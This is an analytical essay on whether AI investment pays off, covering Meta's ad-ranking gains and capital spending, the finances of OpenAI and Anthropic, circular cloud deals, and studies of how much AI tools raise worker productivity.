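Even with random recommendations, Netflix would keep 84% of its engagement, measured as the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day. Ten years of progress in machine learning are worth about 4%. The researchers think the true losses from worse recommendations would be larger, since people would trust them less. But they compared the current system with a basic, untuned version of the older algorithm, which makes the progress look bigger.

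A gain of a few per cent can still be valuable to a large company. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) cites a value of more than $1 billion for Netflix's use of its older algorithm instead of a simple popularity ranking in 2015. Netflix's internal estimates imply that going back to that older algorithm now would cost about as much.

In a 60-day experiment in 2025 covering 8.56 million people, Netflix froze the recommendation system for a random group of subscribers while the rest got each improvement as it came out. Those with the improvements watched 0.37% more hours and played something on 0.21% more days. If 4% is the gain from a decade, then 0.21% in two months is about three times the average pace. The comparison is loose because the 4% comes from a simulation and the 0.21% from an experiment, but it gives no sign that improvements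 to a mature system are running out. Neither study estimates how much computing power the gains required.

### Meta's reported gains

Meta mostly measures its progress in conversions, which are the purchases, sign-ups and other results that advertisers want. The 2025 figures below come from Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). The first-quarter figure comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site, and the rest come from Meta's July 2026 call.

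| Quarter | Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Extending a shared model design to ads for apps | Nearly 3% more conversions from those ads |
| Q3 2025 | Testing a ranking model that uses more data and computing | Over 2% more conversions on Instagram |
| Q1 2026 | Wider use of a ranking model as large as a language model | 1.6% higher conversion rate |
| Q2 2026 | Testing language models that interpret users' preferences | 1% more conversions in apps, from Instagram ads |
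| Q2 2026 | Combining several newer models | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |

Meta's ad revenue is about $252 billion a year at its current rate. If revenue rises in proportion to conversions, a 1% increase in conversions adds about $2.5 billion a year. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, made a similar point in 2025, that small percentage gains on such a large base add up to a lot of money.

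But revenue may not rise at the same rate. An advertiser with a fixed budget gets more sales for the same money, and Meta gains only if the advertiser then spends more. The reported gains also can't be added together, because they apply to different ads and may overlap. The 15.7% is several times larger than anything else in the table, and Meta didn't say what period it covers or how it was measured. Li did say in 2025 that conversions, weighted by their value to advertisers, were growing faster than the number of ads, so Meta wasn't just producing more low-value conversions.

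Meta's most eye-catching figure is for Advantage+, a set of tools that automatically choose an ad's audience, placement and budget. Revenue passing through the fully automated version reached a run rate of $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and more than $75 billion by the second quarter of 2026. These totals overstate what the tools added, because most of these advertisers would presumably have bought ads from Meta anyway and set up their campaigns by hand. Meta had also just finished making full automation the default for sales, app and lead campaigns, so revenue could move into the total without any advertiser spending more. If the tools persuade advertisers to spend 10% more than they otherwise would (an assumed figure), they add about $7 billion of the $75 billion.

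### Why advertising returns are hard to measure

An ad doesn't necessarily cause the purchases that follow it. Platforms use ranking models to show ads to people who are likely to buy, some of whom would have bought anyway. A better model may find more of those people, which raises the platform's reported conversions by more than it raises the advertiser's sales.

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated the size of this effect at Netflix. They compared people who were recommended a title with average subscribers who weren't. The first group was far more likely to watch it, but 51% of the difference came from Netflix having picked people who already wanted to. Another 7% was the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and the remaining 42% came from picking people whom the recommendation was especially likely to sway.

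A randomised holdout solves this problem. The platform withholds an ad from a random group of people who would otherwise have seen it, then compares their purchases with those of the people who were shown it. Because chance alone decides who is in each group, the difference is an unbiased estimate of what the ad caused.

Even large experiments can produce estimates of advertising returns that are too imprecise to use. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Randall Lewis and Justin Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

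The return on advertising is hard to measure because purchases vary enormously from person to person, while an ad changes them only slightly. Suppose a shop's customers spend $7 each on average, with a standard deviation of $70, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. An ad costs 14 cents per person and raises average spending by 35 cents, half of which is profit, so the true return is 25%. In an experiment with a million people in each group, the standard error of the difference is $70 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 10 cents. The 95% confidence interval for extra spending runs from about 16 to 54 cents, which corresponds to a return on ad spending anywhere from a 44% loss to a 94% gain.

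Meta can measure changes to its own models much more precisely, because it can pool results from millions of campaigns. But a simple test of a new ranking model can still overstate the gain. If half of the users get the new model and half keep the old one, both halves draw on the same advertisers' budgets. Some of the apparent gain may be money that advertisers would otherwise have spent on the other half. That part disappears when everyone gets the new model, so the test also has to split each advertiser's budget between the two halves.

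Meta gets paid whether or not its ads cause sales, so for a while it can profit from conversions that would have happened anyway. Its revenue gains are more likely to last if the ads increase sales, since advertisers can also run holdout tests and cut their budgets if the results are poor.

### What has reached Meta's profits?

Meta's revenue has grown quickly throughout, but in the middle of 2026 its costs began to grow much faster. The table uses the annual results from Meta (2026) and its results for the first three quarters of 2026. All changes are from a year earlier.

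| Period | Revenue | Revenue growth | Cost growth | Operating income | Operating income without legal and severance charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $201.0 billion | 22% | 24% | +20% | – |
| Q1 2026 | $56.3 billion | 33% | 35% | +30% | – |
| Q2 2026 | $60.8 billion | 28% | 55% | −8% | +9% |
| Q3 2026 | $64.6 billion | 26% | 68% | −37% | +11% |

The falls in profit reflect large legal and severance charges. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta took a $9.9 billion charge in the third quarter for a settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health, under which it will pay about $18 billion over a decade. The second quarter included $2.4 billion of legal charges and $1.2 billion of severance pay. Even without these charges, profit grew by only about 10%, while revenue grew by more than a quarter.

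Meta's costs rose by $15 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Research and development accounted for $8.7 billion of that, while depreciation across the whole company rose by only $2 billion, so chips are not yet the main reason for the increase. But depreciation in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.4 billion, about a fifth of the $31.1 billion that Meta spent on new equipment and buildings that quarter, so most of the cost of the build-out has yet to be deducted from its profits. The spending has already reduced free cash flow, which fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later.

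Spending on ad ranking may still be a good investment. Meta's costs also include its superintelligence lab, whose products have barely started to earn anything. The published accounts don't separate the lab's costs from spending on ad ranking, so a profitable ad system could be covering the lab's losses.

### Could advertising absorb the computing power?

In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the company could safely build computing capacity ahead of any breakthrough. Some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in seven years or more, and Zuckerberg wanted enough capacity for the earliest dates. If it took longer, Meta would use the spare computing power to improve its ads and recommendations, which he said were badly short of it. Meta could also rent capacity to outsiders. At worst, he argued, Meta would have built a couple of years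 too early, and would take some losses and build more slowly until it needed the extra capacity.

There is good evidence that the ad business can use more computing power. Meta's largest ad model, GEM, was too expensive to run for every ad shown, so Meta used it to train smaller models to run instead. More capacity would let Meta run larger models directly, as it has begun to do. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li said the company was still short of computing power and expected to remain so.

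Using the capacity is easier than earning a return on it, however. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. At a 10% cost of capital over five years, the break-even formula gives

145 / 3.79 = $38 billion of cash a year.

An extra dollar of ad revenue costs little to deliver, so assume that Meta keeps 80 cents of it. (Meta's cost of revenue, which covers running its services, was about 19% of revenue in the second quarter.) The revenue it needs is then

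38.3 / 0.8 = $48 billion a year.

Meta's annualized third-quarter revenue is $258 billion. To cover just one year's spending, the new capacity would therefore have to raise revenue 18 to 19% above what it would otherwise have been, immediately and for all five years.

Meta's annualized revenue grew by $53 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Meta doesn't publish how much of that came from better models rather than more users, new places for ads and a stronger economy. If half did, the models added about $27 billion a year. On the same assumptions, repaying the $72 billion that Meta spent in 2025 would take about $24 billion a year, so ads could plausibly repay it. To repay the 2026 spending as well, the models would have to deliver a further gain nearly twice as large.

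If Meta spent $145 billion every year, the extra revenue it needed would build up to about $239 billion a year by the fifth year, nearly as much as its current total revenue. If revenue kept growing by 26% a year, it would pass $800 billion by then, and the new capacity would have to account for a little over two-fifths of the growth. Better-chosen ads alone seem unlikely to produce that much.

The example sets the target too high in some respects. Buildings last longer than five years, and Meta would have spent something even without the AI boom. Subtracting the $28 billion it spent in 2023 lowers the required gain to about 15%. But the example also leaves out the pay of AI researchers, the capacity Meta rents from other cloud companies, and any delay before new chips start earning. It also assigns all the computing power to the core business, whereas Meta said in 2025 that its superintelligence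 lab's needs were growing fastest. Moving the lab's chips to advertising would take some work, since Meta's tasks need different mixes of processing, memory and networking.

Renting out the surplus is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because if breakthroughs arrived late, other companies that had built for them would have spare capacity too. Rents would probably fall just when Meta wanted to rent out its own.

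The strongest part of Zuckerberg's argument is that Meta can stop building. At some of its newest data centres, Meta can reconsider every four years how much capacity it needs, although it has guaranteed its partners part of the sites' value if it leaves. Li was confident that Meta would find good uses for the capacity due in 2026 and 2027, but much less sure about 2028 onwards. Advertising could make a year or two of overbuilding bearable, especially if Meta then cut back, but it couldn't support spending at the 2026 rate indefinitely.

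Li explained that Meta's older predictive systems are very good at learning from what people have clicked on, but can't reason about what a post contains or why someone might like it. Meta is trying to combine them with large language models, and eventually wants a single model that generates its choice of posts and ads much as a chatbot generates the next word. Part of any future gain in ad revenue will therefore come from generative AI, so the case for the spending is weaker than these figures suggest if only predictive machine learning counts.

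## What do generative AI products earn today?

Meta's accounts mix generative AI with a much older advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. Bernstein and Cummings point out that all of their operating profits and losses therefore come from it. Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026, before listing its shares. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from leaks and what it has told investors.

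| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 2025 operating loss | about $21 billion | about $8 billion |
| Q2 2026 revenue | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 revenue | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Q3 2026 operating loss | about $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.6 billion |
| Latest run rate | about $50 billion (November) | about $80 billion (October) |

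Anthropic's figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research profile based on the company's prospectus, except for the $80 billion, which is Sacra's own estimate. OpenAI's 2025 results are from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and its third-quarter revenue is from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is calculated from the reported growth of almost 50%, and Anthropic's 2025 loss from a ratio that Bernstein and Cummings give. OpenAI's quarterly loss, which leaves out some costs, follows from profit margins that the Wall Street Journal reported, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

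Anthropic's latest run rate is about 17 times its 2025 revenue because the company has grown so fast. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts the run rate at $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion a year later and $47 billion in late May 2026, so sales for most of 2025 were a small fraction of today's. The run rate is the better guide to current demand, but Anthropic has never earned $80 billion in a year, and even four times its third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion.

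Growth has slowed at both companies. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Quarterly revenue can keep rising for a while after sales have stopped growing. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion through December, the company will report about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, 25% more than for the third.

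Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of how its business is performing. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of that is an accounting charge, mostly on convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the right to exchange the notes for shares became more valuable too, and Anthropic recorded that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Its operating loss for the same nine months was $1.26 billion.

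### Who is paying, and for what?

Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, $26.3 billion (79%) came from usage charges and $6.9 billion (21%) from subscriptions. This split doesn't show how much came from coding, probably the best-known use of Anthropic's products, because programmers can pay for the coding agent Claude Code by subscription or by the token.

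Large businesses bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over the past year, up from 950 a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). They accounted for 74% of revenue and averaged about $2.2 million each. About 250 of them spent more than $10 million each, according to the filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The other 40 million or so customers averaged about $230 each.

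OpenAI started with consumer products, but its president said in November 2026 that businesses now provide most of its revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Consumer subscriptions and advertising together must therefore bring in less than $25 billion a year. ChatGPT began showing ads in February, and by August they had reached a run rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of OpenAI's revenue and less than a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users, though advertising could grow a great deal.

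### Why can a lab profit on each sale and still lose money?

A lab pays to train a model before selling it, then pays for computing each time a customer uses it. Long answers cost more than short ones, and an agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one task. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show roughly how these costs compare.

| Cost | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
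| Serving customers | 15 cents |
| Other computing, mainly for developing models | 40 cents |
| Everything else, including staff | 49 cents |
| Total | $1.04 |

The calculation uses Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers, revenue of $16.3 billion and a total computing bill of about $8.9 billion. Kahn's figure for research computing alone is $9.7 billion, more than that total, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other costs. On these numbers, Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, which matches the margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

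Anthropic's serving costs have fallen very quickly as a share of revenue. Kahn reports that the costs themselves rose by 135% in a year, which puts them at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Serving customers then took about 88 cents of each dollar of revenue. Anthropic now earns more from its answers than it spends on serving them.

To see how a profitable product can produce a loss, suppose a lab spends $1 billion training a model in one year. The next year the model earns $3 billion and costs $0.5 billion to serve, so over its life it makes $1.5 billion. But in that second year the lab also spends $4 billion training a successor. Its accounts show

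3 − 0.5 − 4 = −$1.5 billion.

If the successor earns $12 billion and costs $2 billion to serve, it also makes a profit: $6 billion after training costs. The lab will still report a loss that year if it spends more than $10 billion on the third model. It can keep reporting losses for as long as training costs grow fast enough, even if every model earns back its own cost.

A lab that stopped training while its rivals carried on would probably lose much of its revenue, though, so at least some of the 40 cents is a cost of staying in business rather than an optional investment. Customers often use both labs and move work to whichever has the better model, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz attributes much of Anthropic's slower third quarter to this switching, since users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

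Computing costs also pushed Anthropic back into loss in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It bought $5 billion of computing on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its operating margin, excluding such donations and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%.

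OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Even on the adjusted figures, it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from about $2.50 in the second. Revenue would have to more than double for OpenAI to break even at its current costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability".

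### Are the labs like early Amazon or Uber?

Bernstein and Cummings calculated that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60. Optimists often answer that Amazon and Uber also lost money for years, but both ratios are more than double Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. OpenAI also lost about three-quarters as much in 2025 as Uber had lost in eight years.

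The comparison was fair for 2025, but it no longer fits Anthropic. Anthropic's operating loss was about 4 cents per dollar of revenue over the first nine months of 2026. Amazon's was up to about 35 cents in 1999, according to the same comparison. OpenAI's loss has fallen to about $1.09 per dollar, which is still worse than Uber's. Bernstein and Cummings published their post four weeks before Anthropic released its third-quarter accounts, but Anthropic had already made a profit in the second quarter.

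Annual losses also leave out what the companies have promised to spend. Anthropic has signed contracts for about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in seven of its largest computing deals, even if it doesn't need the capacity.

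Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, prefers to compare the labs with the telephone companies that borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable in the 1990s and collapsed when the expected revenue didn't arrive. The labs have mostly avoided debt so far, but a contract they can't cancel works much like a loan, because the payments stay fixed even if sales fall. Goswami also wrote in July that neither lab was close to profitability, which Anthropic's results have since contradicted. The greater danger for Anthropic now is that it has ordered enough computing for a far bigger business than it has today.

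### What do the cloud companies earn from AI?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn money from AI by renting computing to the labs and to other companies, selling their own assistants, and reselling the labs' models. No accounting standard defines AI revenue, so one company's total may include sales that another's leaves out.

Outside estimates of AI revenue differ widely. Goswami puts the AI revenue of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at roughly $35 billion for 2024 and 2025 together. The Stanford estimate, which also covers Oracle and SpaceX, is $277 billion since 2024, including about $180 billion for 2026. That leaves around $100 billion for 2024 and 2025, nearly three times Goswami's figure, and the two extra companies are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

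The labs provide a large part of this revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing, and OpenAI's total costs were about $21 billion. Assuming half of OpenAI's costs were for computing, the two labs together spent around $20 billion on it. The Stanford figures imply that the six companies earn about $45 billion a quarter from AI, so the labs could account for more than two-fifths of that revenue. The share may be lower, because the labs also buy from smaller suppliers and the $45 billion is an average for a year in which sales were rising. It would be higher if computing makes up more than half of OpenAI's costs.

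Cloud suppliers' future revenue depends on the same two customers. OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and Anthropic has committed to buying about $121 billion from Google. If either lab ran short of money, its suppliers would have to find other customers for a lot of capacity.

### Following one circular deal

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, starting with $5 billion, according to InterCapital. Anthropic, for its part, has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes. The first $5 billion could travel like this:

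1. Amazon pays Anthropic $5 billion for shares. This is an investment, so it doesn't reduce Amazon's profit.
2. Anthropic spends the $5 billion on renting Amazon's servers.
3. Amazon reports $5 billion of cloud revenue and still owns the shares.

Amazon has its cash back, minus the cost of running the servers, and its cloud business appears to have grown by $5 billion. The revenue is real in the accounting sense, but it isn't evidence of outside demand, because nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet.

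In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's customers were paying enough to cover Amazon's charges without Amazon's money. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, after a computing bill of $18.8 billion. Anthropic has also promised Amazon more than four times what Amazon invested, so most of that money will have to come from customers or other investors.

Circular deals are more worrying at OpenAI because investors fund about half of its spending. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". Goswami cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that such deals could provide up to 15% of Nvidia's revenue by 2027.

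Bernstein and Cummings argue that if cheaper models took the labs' business, the hyperscalers that supply and invest in those labs would lose both orders for computing and the value of their stakes.

### Will customers keep paying?

Anthropic's best evidence that customers will keep paying is its net revenue retention, which was about 900% in September 2026. This measure compares what a company's customers from a year ago spend now with what they spent then, normally counting those who have left as zero. A group that spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900, so the growth doesn't come only from new customers trying the product. But many businesses moved from small trials to wide use during that year, which they can do only once. The figure would also be very high even if a fair number of customers had left.

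Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than they currently spend. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, up from $10.8 billion in June. The September figure is about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers over the following year. Many other customers can leave at any time, so Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who commit for several years. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September, though their share fell to 21% in the third quarter.

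Companies are cutting back on AI spending, and AT&T and other large firms are switching more of their work to open-weight models, according to reports in The Economist and the New York Times cited by Bernstein and Cummings. Anyone with suitable computers can run these models without paying a lab, because their developers publish the trained parameters. The coding program Cursor has its own model, built on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

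Despite these examples, total spending has not yet fallen. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Extra use added about ten times as much revenue as lower prices took away. Moves to open-weight models hurt the labs more than the owners of data centres, because those models still need chips. The cloud companies would lose revenue only if the cheaper models needed much less computing and customers didn't respond by using them more.

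The shortage of computing suggests that demand is strong for now. Anthropic probably would not have paid a premium for half of its third-quarter computing if it had plenty of spare capacity. But some of that computing may have been used for training, so the shortage may partly reflect competition between the labs. Goswami also reports that the newest chips are scarce and data-centre space in Northern Virginia is almost full, yet many companies that bought their own AI chips use them well under half the time.

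### How much of the money depends on future AI?

Nearly all of the labs' own revenue comes from customers paying for abilities that exist today. Four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, and customers who can leave without notice have little reason to pay for tokens in the hope that a later model will be better. Some firms are no doubt experimenting to prepare for that model, but they could do so for much less than $2 million a year. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and this revenue is less secure because the company may cut them off.

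In the first half of 2026, only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill went toward serving customers, and most of the rest went toward building models it had yet to sell. All of this spending is AI revenue for the cloud companies that supply the computing. If Anthropic stopped developing better models, they would lose much of that revenue even if its customers kept buying as much as before.

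Anthropic can at least pay for this research largely out of sales, and it also has a great deal of investors' money in reserve. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced a final count of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which brings the total to about $93.5 billion.

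OpenAI now has to use about $10.9 billion of investors' money each quarter. If all of it went to the six big cloud companies, it would make up nearly 25% of the AI revenue in the Stanford estimate. The real share is smaller, since OpenAI also pays staff and other suppliers. By this rough measure, at least 75% of the cloud companies' AI revenue doesn't depend on investors covering OpenAI's losses, though some of that revenue still comes from spending on research into future models.

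## How much more do workers produce with AI tools?

Businesses will keep paying the AI labs only if the tools are worth more to them than they cost. For a company that buys a coding agent or a customer-service assistant, most of that value depends on how much more its employees get done. Researchers have measured this by running randomised experiments, comparing workers who got a tool early with those who got it late, asking workers, and estimating from usage logs. The results range from workers being 19% slower to several times faster. The methods partly measure different things, and the tools improved greatly between 2022 and 2026.

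Some studies report time saved and others report extra output, so their percentages can't be compared directly. If AI cuts the time per task by 30%, a worker can do 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many tasks in the same hours, or 43% more. If it cuts the time by 80%, the worker can do five times as many.

### Experiments and staggered roll-outs

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments on 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 suggested code as the developer typed. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the shared code. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so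 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

The estimate is so imprecise partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders some months later raised that to 42.5%. To find the effect of using the tool, rather than of being offered it, researchers divide the difference in output between the groups by the difference in the share of people using the tool. If the group with access produces 5% more and its share of users is 20 points higher, the estimated gain per user is 5/0.2 = 25%. An error of two points in the 5% then becomes an error of ten points in the result. The estimate also applies only to the kind of people who accept such an offer.

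Counting pull requests can also mislead, because a developer can split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues argue that pull requests probably stay fairly similar in size within one organisation. That was more plausible for a tool that completed lines of code than for today's agents, which can write whole pull requests.

Companies often introduce a tool in stages, so researchers can compare workers who already have it with those still waiting. The comparison is fair if both groups would have improved at the same rate without the tool. It overstates the gain if managers start with teams that were about to improve anyway.

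*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used this method to study 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American company that sells business software. The AI assistant ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and suggested replies during each chat, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained 30%, and those with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience but no assistant. The best workers gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

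This is probably because the model had learned from the best agents' chats and passed their methods on to everyone else. Agents retained some of what they learned, since those who had been using the assistant still did better when it broke down than before they had it. Fewer new workers quit as well, which saves the employer money but isn't measured by issues per hour.

Other experiments find the largest gains among people who start out behind. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with it, and people with less education improved most. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an AI assistant shortened customer-service chats and raised ratings, but *Generative AI in Action* (2026) presents evidence that the assistant could disrupt the way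 top performers worked.

### Why were experienced developers slower?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in a 2025 experiment that AI tools made experienced developers less productive. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks in open-source projects they already worked on, 246 in total. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't inflate the result by splitting up their work.

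The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists had predicted savings of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

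These developers were unusually hard to help because they already knew their projects well, having worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards and a lot of unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its code and another 4% waiting for it. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

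The experiment covered sixteen people in one demanding setting, so we can't conclude much from it about programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues say that AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. It is stronger evidence about how well people judge a tool's effect on their own work, since experienced professionals were off by about 40 percentage points after weeks of use.

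The experiment may also have missed some of the work where AI helped most. One participant later wrote in a post on the forum LessWrong, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, about withholding tasks from the study that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

### What happens when people refuse to work without AI?

Developers holding back tasks became a much bigger problem in METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The original ten took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

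More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

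Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves five hours on each of four tasks and half an hour on each of the other six, so the true saving is 23 hours out of 100, or 23%. If the developer leaves the first four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 5%.

METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Agents have also made it harder to measure the time a developer spends on a task, since the developer may work on something else while an agent runs, or run several at once.

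The refusals show that developers badly wanted the tools, but they are weak evidence that the tools sped up their work. Developers in the first experiment also thought well of tools that were slowing them down.

### Workers' own estimates

Surveys are cheap, can cover a person's whole job and can keep up with new models. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, about half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

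The two answers differ because people take on extra tasks when those tasks take less time. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. The work went ten times as fast, but if the researcher would have spent at most two hours on a dashboard, the gain is worth one hour rather than nine.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a smaller average boost of about 50%, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*.

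Comparing speeds also doesn't work when somebody couldn't have done the work without AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of developers, 45% of the answers described doing familiar work faster, but 37% described work that AI had made feasible, by supplying a missing skill or making a neglected job worth doing. Not all of this new work will be valuable.

### Estimates from usage logs

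Usage logs cover far more tasks than any experiment. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) sampled 100,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from September 2025 and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. Claude estimated an average task length of about 90 minutes without AI and a time saving of about 80%.

Nobody observed any of these tasks being done by hand, so the comparison depends on Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken. On a set of software tasks, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for people's estimates. A conversation also doesn't record how long the user spends checking the answer afterwards. People tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the 80% can't be applied to the rest of their work.

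METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026. It estimated that they worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks with the tool. The researcher treats this range as a rough upper limit on the true gain, partly because the staff wouldn't have done some of the work without the tool. For one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of pull requests.

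Most people also do things that an agent doesn't speed up. Someone who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings produces (4 × 4 + 4)/8 = 2.5 times as much as they would without the agent. If they coded for only one hour and spent the other seven in meetings, they would produce (1 × 4 + 7)/8 = 1.375 times as much.

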